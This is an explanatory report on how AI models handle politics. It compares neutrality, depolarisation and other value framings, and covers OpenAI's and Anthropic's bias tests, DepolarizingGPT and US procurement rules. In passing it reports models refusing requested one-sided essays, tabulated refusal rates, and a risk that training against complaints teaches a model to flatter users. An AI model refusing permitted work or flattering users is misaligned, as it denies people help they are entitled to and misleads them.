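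The flowchart covers only neutrality. This table adds depolarisation and two tasks that go beyond answering one person's question:

| Request | Neutral model | Depolarising model | Rule with the better case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should the rich pay more tax?" | Gives the best case for each view and no verdict | Stresses shared goals or recommends a compromise | Neutrality first |
| "Did the governor's tax cut pay for itself?" | Reports the evidence, whichever party it helps | May soften findings that would anger one party | Neutrality first, with accuracy above both aims |
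| "Write the strongest case for abolishing inheritance tax." | Writes it as well as it would write the opposite case | Tones it down or adds counterarguments | Neutrality first |
| "Their voters are idiots. Tell me I'm right." | Responds in the same way whichever party the user means | Challenges the contempt | Neutrality first, which leaves room to challenge it |
| Two neighbours want help settling a row about political signs | Favours neither and imposes no solution | Calms the argument and looks for an agreement | A separate aim for this setting |
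| A platform wants a model to order its users' posts | Applies one rule to posts from every side | Moves bridging posts up and abusive ones down | A separate aim, limited by equal treatment |

### Questions about values and facts

OpenAI's rules include almost the same question about taxing the rich. The example answer describes the revenue and fairness that supporters expect, then the lost investment and tax avoidance that opponents fear, and gives no verdict. A developer who also wants less division can still choose between equally neutral wordings, such as one that describes each side's reasons in terms its own supporters would accept. Maximum equal approval offers a way to test whether they would accept them. An answer that recommended a compromise would no longer be neutral.

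Drift towards the centre is fairly easy to detect. The developer can change the current top tax rate in the prompt and ask again. If the model recommends a small increase when the rate is 30%, and again when it is 50%, it is probably following the status quo rather than weighing the arguments. Fake nuance is harder to spot. Goldfarb and colleagues mark answers as failures if they call an issue complicated and then present only one side.

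Neither aim should change what the model reports on the factual question. If the tax cut lost money, a depolarising model might play down the evidence to avoid upsetting the governor's supporters. A clumsy attempt at neutrality might produce false balance, which Goldfarb and colleagues also count as a failure.

They also cover loaded questions, such as "Why did the governor's tax cut bankrupt the state?" If revenue fell but the state could still pay its bills, the model should correct the word "bankrupt" but not overcorrect by defending the tax cut.

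Failures on facts often show up in small choices of wording. A model might write "economists found" when the evidence helps one party and "critics claim" when equally strong evidence helps the other. If the aim of depolarisation is interfering, answers will get vaguer as the evidence gets more one-sided.

### One-sided essays and contempt for opponents

Goldfarb et al. and OpenAI agree that writing a one-sided argument on request is neutral and that refusing isn't. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an argument in favour of limiting buildings to three storeys. A reply that refuses and points out the drawbacks of such limits breaks OpenAI's rules.

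Adding a rebuttal to every essay, as a depolarising developer might want, would annoy a student preparing for a debate. The model could instead offer to argue the other side afterwards. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people who defended their own view against an AI opponent were much better at seeing the other side's perspective than the small group who defended it in an essay alone (d = 0.74). It made little difference whether the AI was combative or cooperative. But the same exercise had a worse result for democratic norms, so the model should leave the choice to the user.

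A test with paired prompts should show whether the model writes weaker essays for one camp or adds more warnings to them. To find out whether the essays polarise people, the developer would have to survey those who requested or read them, because two equally inflammatory essays would pass the same test.

When users express contempt for their political opponents, a model could either agree with them or challenge them, whichever party they support. Both policies treat the parties alike, so the developer can choose the one that better reduces polarisation without giving up any neutrality.

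The experiments on agreeable bots suggest how to do this without lecturing the user. One-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. A model could therefore acknowledge a user's anger without agreeing with an insult: "I can see why that vote made you furious. I wouldn't call everyone who supported it an idiot, though, and some of them had reasons you might want to hear."

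The developer can check for bias by swapping the parties' names and seeing whether the model defends one party's voters more warmly. User complaints are a poor measure of bias because people tend to regard a bot that agrees with them as unbiased. Training the model to reduce these complaints could teach it to flatter everyone.

### Mediation between two users

The two neighbours have asked for help with their conflict, so reducing hostility is part of the model's job. Neutrality still limits how the model does this. Hale and Gratch (2026) explain in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* that a common standard for human mediators is to favour neither party and let the parties choose the solution themselves.

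Hale and Gratch had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with an AI playing the buyer. Some disputes had no mediator, some had an inexperienced human one, and some had an AI told to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the human ones did and suggested more trade-offs.

These results may not carry over to politics. A seller can offer a refund if the buyer removes a bad review, but people can't trade their beliefs about abortion. A row over signs is easier to settle, because the neighbours could agree to allow them only in the last two weeks before an election. The mediators in the experiment also knew how much each party cared about each issue, whereas a chatbot would have to ask. Their instructions also included unreasonable demands as a reason to step in. In a political dispute, the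 neighbours may disagree about which demands are unreasonable, so the model's own bias could affect when it steps in.

Stray and colleagues point out that people with close connections to a conflict can sometimes mediate it effectively, so mediation doesn't always require strict neutrality. But an AI model has no such connection to either neighbour, so it probably has to earn their trust by being even-handed.

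Unequal power makes the task harder. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior member. When an AI posted its own counterarguments, the junior members felt less isolated and more satisfied. When it paraphrased their private comments for the group, they took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Senior members discounted the messages because they came from an AI, which left the junior members feeling ignored.

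The share of disputes that end in agreement is a misleading measure of success, because a mediator could raise it by wearing down whichever person is less stubborn. The developer should also check who made the concessions and how satisfied each person was.

### Ranking posts

A social media feed has to rank posts, and its users rarely choose how. Chronological order may look neutral, but it didn't reduce polarisation in an earlier large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

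A six-month study tested five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension that changed their feeds. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other fell by 1.5 points out of 100. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. There was no clear effect on empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

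Two of the alternatives clearly reduced affective polarisation on their own. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity and demoted insults and outrage. The other added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. This is close to applying maximum equal approval to a feed, but it had no clear effect on polarisation by itself.

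A 1.5-point change is small, but a platform can keep applying the new ranking to every user. Stray, Baker and colleagues also expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, including on phones, because people who post would adapt to the ranking. The gain seems worth having if the platform applies one rule to all sides, but it's too small to justify a rule that singles out one party's posts.

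Users may learn to exploit the ranking, for instance by posting sarcastic questions that a program wrongly classifies as curious. The feed may also fill up with bland posts while protest groups lose their audience. A platform can detect that loss by tracking how many people see posts from protest movements as well as from the main parties.

A ranking based on agreement between left and right can also miss other divisions, as Community Notes does with trust in institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos found a different problem in the smallest language communities, where helpful notes remain unpublished because too few people can rate them. A feed that relied on users' ratings could bury good posts in those languages for the same reason, even if everyone who saw them approved.

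## Choosing between value framings, and who may choose

Even a clear rule for conflicts between neutrality and depolarisation leaves gaps, because nobody can write instructions for every political question. Raters and test designers fill these gaps by considering the purpose of the instructions. A value framing is the value a developer gives as that purpose when specifying a model's political behaviour, such as OpenAI's objectivity or Anthropic's fairness. Two developers could write nearly the same rules and still end up with different models because their raters had different values in mind.

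### Five values and one question

Suppose a user asks whether the government should introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Here is how five framings might shape the reply:

| Framing | What the model tries to do | Reply | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Report the evidence accurately | Describes trial results, the probable cost and what nobody knows yet | Presents a value judgement as a finding |
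| Fairness between sides | Give each side an equal hearing | Makes the best case for and against in equal depth | Creates false balance on facts |
| The user's independence | Help users reach their own conclusions | Asks what matters to the user and what would change their mind | Frustrates someone who wanted information |
| Mediation | Help opponents find terms they can accept | Asks what each side couldn't live with, then suggests a local trial | Pushes for agreement when one side is right |
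| Integration of opposed values | Combine the values of each side in a new proposal | Recommends topping up low wages, to join security with work | Presents a policy of its own as if it were above politics |

A mediator leaves the outcome to the people in the dispute, whereas a model that integrates values proposes one.

A model can challenge users and still respect their independence. CivicChats, a chatbot about ballot measures, has one mode that explains a measure even-handedly, one that argues against whatever the user thinks, and one that asks which values lie behind the user's reaction. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats as a response to assistants that just agree with people. The arguing mode tells supporters and opponents opposite things, as Walter's depolarising bot did, but users choose it knowing what it does, and it isn't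 meant to lead them to a particular position.

### DepolarizingGPT and the integrating answer

David Rozado, a data scientist in New Zealand, and Steve McIntosh, co-founder of the Institute for Cultural Evolution, an American think tank, built a chatbot around integration. McIntosh (2023) announced it as DepolarizingGPT in December 2023. It gives three answers to every prompt: one from the left, one from the right and one from a "depolarizing" or "integrating" viewpoint. Rozado and McIntosh argue in *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization* that every model has some bias, so developers should present several responsible views rather than deny having a bias. Rozado told Fox News that people who see all three answers can look beyond their own views and make up their own minds.

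The two men made the three versions by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected texts. The left-wing version learned from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and from writers such as Joseph Stiglitz. The right-wing version learned from *National Review*, *City Journal* and writers such as Thomas Sowell. The integrating version learned from 14,293 snippets of text from McIntosh's institute and his book *Developmental Politics*, according to *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024). Its answers therefore draw on a single school of thought, unlike the left and right answers, which draw on many authors who often disagree with one another.

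Rozado found that fine-tuning on a modest amount of text was enough to move a model to a chosen part of the political spectrum. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), the left-wing and right-wing versions gave policy recommendations that mostly matched their labels.

The integrating answer is harder to check, because its makers say it should "transcend centrism". A centrist who heard one side ask for a basic income of $1,000 a month and the other ask for nothing might propose $500. Someone writing an integrating answer would look for the values behind the demands, perhaps security on one side and self-reliance on the other, and design a policy that serves both, such as a wage top-up for low earners. That policy isn't halfway between $1,000 and nothing, so the method differs from splitting the difference. Rozado and McIntosh admit that some of the bot's answers fall short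 of this aim.

A wage top-up is still a policy that people can object to. It gives nothing to someone who looks after a sick parent full time, and taxpayers who oppose redistribution have to help fund it.

The institute's own work shows even more clearly that the integrating answer is a political view. The Institute for Cultural Evolution's (2022) *Platform of Policy Recommendations* covers climate change, immigration, healthcare and other issues, and aims at solutions that combine modernist, progressive and traditional values. On abortion, the institute calls for a national compromise and suggests that the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right may ultimately help to secure a woman's right to an abortion. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child would hardly feel that this proposal had integrated their values. The institute's *Online Exercises* include a test called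 "Are You A Developmentalist?", which scores people on how far they agree with twelve political statements, so developmentalism is one political position among others that people can agree or disagree with.

The chatbot can still be useful. Showing a labelled political view next to two rivals is a form of output transparency, and a user may find the integrating answer more helpful than the other two. But the label "depolarizing" implies a benefit, while "left-wing" and "right-wing" only describe an answer's political position, so "developmentalist" would be a fairer name.

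An upgrade may also have made the comparison less equal. In *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT The 3-Answer Political AI Chatbot*, McIntosh reports that the integrating answer now runs on GPT-4o, but mentions no such change for the other two. If they still run on an older model, users may prefer the integrating answer just because it is better written. Rozado and McIntosh give no measurements of whether users became less hostile, so they have not shown that the chatbot depolarises its users.

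### Four criteria for a framing

A developer can compare framings by asking four questions about each.

One test of a value framing is whether each side would accept it without knowing whom it favours. The developer could show people on both sides the written rules with every party and example removed, ask whether they agree to them, and then reveal the answers the rules produce. If one side changes its mind in large numbers, the rules were less neutral than they sounded. Asking only about the value itself would not be enough, because nearly everyone supports objectivity until they see which sources are counted as reliable.

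A good framing is one that the developer can state publicly and that still works after everyone has read it. The bot in the British disclosure experiment, by contrast, lost half its effect with disclosure.

One way to test a value framing is to imagine the other party in office and consider whether its officials could keep the text unchanged. An instruction to avoid "dogmas such as" one side's favourite idea fails this test, because the next government will want a different example.

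Can anyone test it? Some result that an outsider could observe has to count as a failure.

| Framing | Acceptable to both sides in advance | Works when public | Survives a change of government | Testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Yes in principle, less so once someone names the sources | Yes | Partly, because officials can dispute which experts count | Yes for facts, poorly for values |
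| Fairness between sides | Yes, if equivalent requests get equal help | Yes | Yes | Yes, with paired requests and surveys of both sides |
| The user's independence | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly, because people define independence differently |
| Mediation | Yes for people who asked for it | Yes | Yes | Partly, through agreements and satisfaction |
| Integration | No, because some people reject the resulting policy | Yes, if labelled as a view | Doubtful, because it depends on a policy platform | Partly, through approval on both sides |

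Fairness between sides is the best framing for a general assistant. Its main weakness is false balance, so it works best alongside objectivity, which can cover the factual part of a question.

The user's independence is more useful as a limit than as a complete framing. It rules out manipulation and hidden aims, but it doesn't settle which arguments about a basic income a model should include. The CivicChats team tests part of it by scoring conversations on whether the bot is even-handed, challenges users appropriately and avoids flattering them, although a high score doesn't show that users think for themselves any better afterwards.

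Integration does worst because the model has to recommend something. That may be fine in a product people choose for its viewpoint, as they might choose a columnist. In an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, it would spread one think tank's or company's politics under a name few people would think to question.

### Does honest and harmless training favour the left?

Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, a goal they call alignment. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. If so, no framing can make a model both well aligned and neutral, and researchers who complain about left-wing bias are in effect complaining about alignment.

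The argument about harm starts from the claim in moral psychology that progressives give special weight to avoiding harm and to fairness, while conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and the sacred. Developers write guidelines that cover hate speech, discrimination and other harms at length, but they don't instruct a model to honour tradition, so a model that follows the guidelines will sound progressive.

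The argument about honesty is that honest models follow expert consensus, which people on the far right are more likely to reject on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff cites research in which training models to be more truthful also moved them to the left. A model that gave fringe claims equal weight could look neutral, but it would be less honest.

Accuracy comes before neutrality on questions of fact, so the point about honesty is partly correct. But accuracy can also favour the political right. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, one of the mistaken beliefs was that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, which tends to be a more popular idea on the left. Honesty also can't explain a political lean on questions that facts don't settle, such as whether a murderer deserves to die.

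The point about harm is weaker, because people on both sides appeal to harm. Opponents of abortion think it harms a child, and supporters of strict sentencing want to protect future victims. "Avoid harm" favours the left only after developers and raters have decided whose harm counts and how much. Hagendorff comes close to conceding this by describing a possible right-wing alignment built on community, authority and sacredness, and adding that current guidelines don't consider it. If so, the lean is a product of current practice and is not inevitable.

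Helpfulness plays almost no part in the argument, although it supports the opposite conclusion. A model that writes a weaker speech for a conservative than for a progressive is less helpful to the conservative.

The evidence shows that AI models do lean politically, but not that alignment requires this lean. Rozado gave 24 chat models 11 political tests around the end of 2023. On the Political Compass Test, where negative scores mean left and libertarian, they averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions. Results depend on the test, since the Nolan Test classed most of the same models as centrist. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a GPT model still landed firmly in the left-libertarian corner of the Political Compass.

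Post-training seems to strengthen a political lean that base models already have. Hagendorff cites Rozado's work as evidence that base models show no lean, which is what we would expect if alignment were the cause, but Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive. Base models gave invalid answers 42% of the time, compared with 11% for chat models, and the program that interpreted their answers agreed with Rozado's own reading in only 56% of the cases checked. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* examined policy recommendations instead of test answers and found that base models also leaned left, though generally less than chat models. Post-training can also push models in different directions, as it did in Bladon and Bent's comparison of Western and Chinese models.

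Rozado's right-wing chatbot doesn't refute Hagendorff either, because nobody checked whether it was as honest and harmless as the original. A fair test would train a model to treat the two sides' values equally, then check whether it made more factual errors or helped more people do dangerous things than before. If it did neither, the lean wasn't needed for honesty or harmlessness; otherwise, the developer would know how much of each is lost by making the model neutral.

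Hagendorff also lists studies that link left-wing governments to better public health and less inequality, and conservatives to more rigid thinking. Many of these findings are correlations. A developer who used them to justify a political lean would also fail the first criterion, because conservatives would not agree in advance to a model built on the premise that their politics makes people worse off.

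### An experiment to compare framings

Some of the verdicts on the five framings are guesses about how people would react, so a developer should test them in an experiment with one underlying model and five system prompts, one per framing. The developer would randomly assign each participant a framing and a political issue. Everyone assigned the same issue would start with the same question, then continue in their own words.

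Two more groups make the results easier to interpret. One chats with the model about pets, which shows how much people's answers change when they just take the survey twice. The other reads a good written account of the issue, because in Walter's second trial a page of text did at least as well as a bot.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fact-checkers who don't know the framing mark errors and serious omissions |
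| Approval by side | People on each side say whether the answer represents their view fairly |
| Opinion change | The same opinion question before and after, compared with both extra groups |
| Hostility | Separate ratings of participants' own side and the outgroup |
| Later use | How many people on each side come back to the assistant in the next month |

Later use matters because a framing that people admire and then abandon won't do much good. But later use alone doesn't show that a framing is good, since flattery also brings people back.

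A badly written prompt could make a good framing look bad, so the developer should ask several supporters of each framing to write a version of its prompt, and spread participants across the versions. Half of each group could see the framing's name and rules before they start, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the label.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Effects in this field are often small, so a reasonable target is d = 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation. If ratings of the outgroup have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 2 points on the thermometer, about as much as Piccardi and colleagues achieved by re-ordering people's feeds. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is

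n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / d².

The value 1.960 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With d = 0.1,

n = 2 × 7.85 / 0.01 = 1,570.

Seven groups would need 10,990 people. If 30% drop out before a follow-up a month later, as in Walter's first trial, the developer has to recruit 15,700. Walter's first trial, which split 811 people between two bots, was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.2 but would probably have missed one of 0.1.

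Comparing all five framings with one another takes even more people, about 2,660 per group, because any of the ten pairs could differ by chance and the 5% risk of a false positive has to be divided among them. Testing whether a framing affects one side more than the other takes four times the basic number, or 6,280 per group, because it means comparing two differences, each based on half the participants. It would be cheaper to measure unequal treatment by sending the model paired requests, and to use human participants only for questions that require them.

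The developer should also say in advance which outcome matters most. Suppose the integrating framing reduces hostility by 0.15, but one side approves of it far less than the other does. Supporters of the framing could then stress the drop in hostility, and critics the gap in approval. The CivicChats team has preregistered a study, committing in advance to a plan for comparing its three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot. The study measures how well voters understand a ballot measure, how confident they are and how well they justify their positions. The University of Chicago doesn't list hostility among the outcomes, so the study may reveal more about independence than about depolarisation.

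### Developers, experts and the public

An experiment can show what each framing does, but someone still has to decide which results matter. Developers make this choice by default. They know their models best and can change them quickly, but they also want to sell to both parties' supporters and avoid trouble with whoever is in power. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, the political economist Andy Hall argues that developers' staff aren't experts in contested political facts and bring commercial and ideological biases.

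Hall advises Forum AI, an organisation that wants independent experts to set the standard instead. He also helped create the flowchart for neutral answers. To produce it, Goldfarb and colleagues showed senior experts the same AI answers and asked them to explain their verdicts. A small team turned the recurring reasons into rules, with examples of answers that pass and fail. A senior expert settled ordinary disagreements over how to apply the rules, while deeper ones went to a larger group and, if necessary, a majority vote. The team then built an AI judge that reproduces the experts' verdicts on neutrality fairly well, scoring 0.86 where 1 is perfect.

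This procedure is more careful than asking a model whether an answer seems balanced. But the experts agreed less about which way a slanted answer leaned, which is what the parties argue about. Their agreement on this was 0.65, just under the researchers' own minimum of 0.67. Goldfarb and colleagues also accept that an equally qualified panel might have reached different standards. Their experts come from fields such as intelligence, journalism, law and academia, and the advisory board is bipartisan. Such a panel can balance Democrats with Republicans and still leave out people who distrust established institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos found that trust in these institutions was the second dividing line among Community Notes raters.

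The researchers publish their standards but keep the test prompts secret so companies can't train for the test. This is sensible, but outsiders have to take some of the results on trust.

Members of the public can judge better than experts whether an answer treats their own view fairly. Stanford's business school gives the example of an Alibaba model that recommended abolishing the death penalty because it allows no second chance. Users saw the answer as left-leaning. It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, an omission that supporters of the death penalty would easily spot.

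But the public isn't a good judge of facts, and people tend to mistake agreement for lack of bias. The developer could have experts write the rules on evidence and people from both sides judge answers about values. The developer would still choose the framing and have to publish it, so that critics know who is responsible.

### The US government as a buyer

Governments have a democratic mandate that companies and experts lack, but they also have the most to gain from a model that portrays them favourably. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a July order on federal purchases, is the main American attempt by a government to choose a value framing. It allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles.

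The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

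The first principle is objectivity, and the second combines neutrality of intention with transparency. A company with a slanted model could therefore arguably comply if the slant was unintended or disclosed. The order tells the budget office to let vendors meet this requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results.

Supporters of the order can point to real failures. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. It also doesn't regulate private sales, and a government may reasonably refuse to pay for inaccurate products. Forum AI calls the budget office's guidance "a reasonable start" but insists that officials shouldn't judge individual answers.

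That guidance is OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It requires every new federal contract for a language model to include terms on the two principles, and it gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests with paired political prompts. The memo doesn't set a pass mark or specify which test to use. It doesn't bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

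OMB also left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle. Those words are the order's weakest point under the criteria for a framing. A future president could replace "DEI" with "climate denial", so what counts as neutral depends on who is in office. The order also lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts that make up DEI. Researchers study both, and an official might mistake a truthful summary of their findings for dogma.

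Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* found the same tension in a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. The law firm noted that the draft had no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure.

The GSA then changed its position several times. Its March 2026 draft named DEI and asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft dropped the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" compliance. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that a trade coalition objected that contractors who only resell or run someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Another trade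 association, ACT (2026), asked the government to disclose the benchmarks it would use.

The final clause came out at the end of September. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time.

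Critics were relieved, though not entirely. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman says the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the label to reject vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause still leaves some room for political pressure, though less than before.

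That worry is plausible. Forum AI recounts that when the administration cut Anthropic out of federal contracts in early 2026, the dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, yet the defence secretary announced that the department's AI "will not be woke". So far there is little sign that companies have changed their models' politics to please Washington. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok's politics had shifted significantly with the political change in Washington.

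As of early December 2026, the order and the memo remain in force. The GSA clause took effect on 19 October, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) says that a formal rule-making process will follow. The Pentagon took a different approach from the GSA. In a memo dated 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them templates that keep the "Unbiased AI Principles" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

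A developer may therefore face different wording from two agencies that buy the same model. But the order, the memo and the GSA clause all use vendors' documents, so a company that has published its framing, its system prompt and its results on paired prompts already has most of what a buyer can ask for. It can supply these documents without adopting any government's list of dogmas.

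## Testing whether a model meets its stated aim

Holding a company to its political aim requires a test that measures that aim. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an aim and a test, and outside researchers have tested both companies' models with their own methods. The results range from near-perfect even-handedness to a clear left-wing slant, largely because the tests measure different things.

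### Stated aims that mix neutrality with depolarisation

OpenAI wants its models to be objective about politics by default. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says users should be able to explore controversial ideas without the model steering them towards a worldview or simply echoing their opinions.

OpenAI's Model Spec has included an aim close to depolarisation alongside objectivity from the start. The default behaviours in the 2024 version, which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, include "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate". If a user writes that the other party's voters are vermin, a model can hardly discourage the hatred without trying to change the user's mind.

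The same mixture appears in OpenAI's bias test, which counts "user escalation", or amplifying the user's slant, as a fault. Suppose a model answers an angry liberal with an even angrier liberal reply, and an angry conservative with an even angrier conservative one. Both replies lose marks, even though the model treated the two users alike. OpenAI penalises such replies because they reinforce the user's framing and so aren't objective, but a developer who wanted to reduce division would penalise them too.

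Anthropic's guidance for Claude has a clearer order of rank. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, and its other guidance should be consistent with it. According to Anthropic's April 2026 election update, the constitution includes even-handedness as a principle. The character traits that the company rewards in training are more varied:

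| What the trait commits Claude to | Closest aim |
|---|---|
| No rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" | Neutrality of effect |
| No rhetoric that could "sow division" | Depolarisation |
| Respect for traditional values alongside progressive ones | Fairness between sides |
| Informing people, because it isn't Claude's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives" | The user's independence |

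(The trait about traditional values is also a counterexample to Hagendorff's claim that developers' guidelines leave tradition out.)

These traits can conflict. When a user calls the other side's voters idiots, some pushback would fit the trait about division, but letting the insult stand would fit the trait about pushing people. Claude is also supposed to avoid rhetoric that people could use in political advertisements, but the company's own test scores it higher for writing good persuasive essays for both sides. A campaign could use a good essay in favour of a tax cut in a leaflet. The early-2025 Model Spec, as summarised in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, draws a clearer line by letting models present views from anywhere on the spectrum but not help with the targeted manipulation of political views.

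Anthropic calls its list of traits experimental and revises it regularly. The constitution takes precedence over the traits, so equal treatment is the fairest aim to hold Claude to. This aim applies only to Anthropic's own products, because businesses that build on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values.

### OpenAI's test: five faults and five slants

OpenAI built its October 2025 test from 100 topics drawn from party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, one charged liberal and one charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question describes the country as "being invaded" and asks why the military doesn't make the border safer.

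The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer separately for each of the five faults, then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased. OpenAI used its reference answers to check that the grader scored accurately.

The two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones. When they showed bias, it was usually by stating political opinions as their own, covering one side more fully, or escalating. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

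Charged liberal prompts pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. This could mean that liberals sway the models more easily, but the prompts aren't equivalent. The liberal prompt about the border mentions racism and dying children, while the conservative one mentions an invasion and a loss of control. If the liberal prompts were simply more provocative, a model with no political bias could produce the same result. OpenAI could test this by asking people from both parties to rate how inflammatory each prompt is.

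OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That share is calculated from all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 200 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. The 0.01% figure helps estimate how often an average user meets bias, but someone who asks about politics every day needs the share of political responses.

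The test leaves out answers that draw on web search. It began with American English, though OpenAI says early results suggest that the same faults appear elsewhere. GPT-5 thinking was both a grader and one of the models tested.

### Anthropic's test: matched requests

Anthropic's November 2025 test compares pairs of answers instead of scoring single ones. It combines 150 topics with nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence or telling a funny story, to make 1,350 pairs of prompts. In a pair about healthcare, one prompt might ask for help from a Democratic point of view and the other from a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two answers on even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing views and refusals.

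| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers that acknowledge opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic has found that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5's score of 89% might therefore understate how even-handed ChatGPT is in ordinary use.

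Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, although only 35% of its answers acknowledged an opposing view. Both figures can be true because even-handedness is measured across pairs of answers, while acknowledgement of opposing views is measured in single answers. If one user asks for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another asks for an essay against them, two equally strong one-sided essays count as even-handed even if neither mentions the other side.

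About 130 of the 200 answers, which formed 100 pairs, contained no opposing view. Even if 12 of those came from the six uneven pairs, the other 118 came from the 94 even-handed pairs. Each pair has two answers, so at least 59 of the even-handed pairs included an answer that gave only one side.

Whether 35% is too low depends on the aim. It isn't a failure for a developer who promises equal help, since many of the prompts ask for one side's case, but it would disappoint a developer who wants every reader to see both sides. The test also gives that second developer little evidence about open questions, because a model that argues any side on request may still favour one when a user asks for advice. Pradhan and colleagues found this with six newer models.

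### Models as graders

Paying people to read thousands of answers for every new version of a model would be impractical, so both tests depend on AI graders. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its grader, then had two other models regrade part of the material. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%.

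These percentages look better than they are, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, which is roughly the average score of the six models, they would still agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

or 82% of them. Agreement of 92% is therefore 10 points better than chance out of a possible 18. That is respectable but not close to perfect. On the same assumption, the human graders barely beat chance, which suggests that people don't share a firm idea of what makes a pair even-handed. The models' greater consistency doesn't prove that they are right, since models that learned from similar text and similar raters may overlook the same slant.

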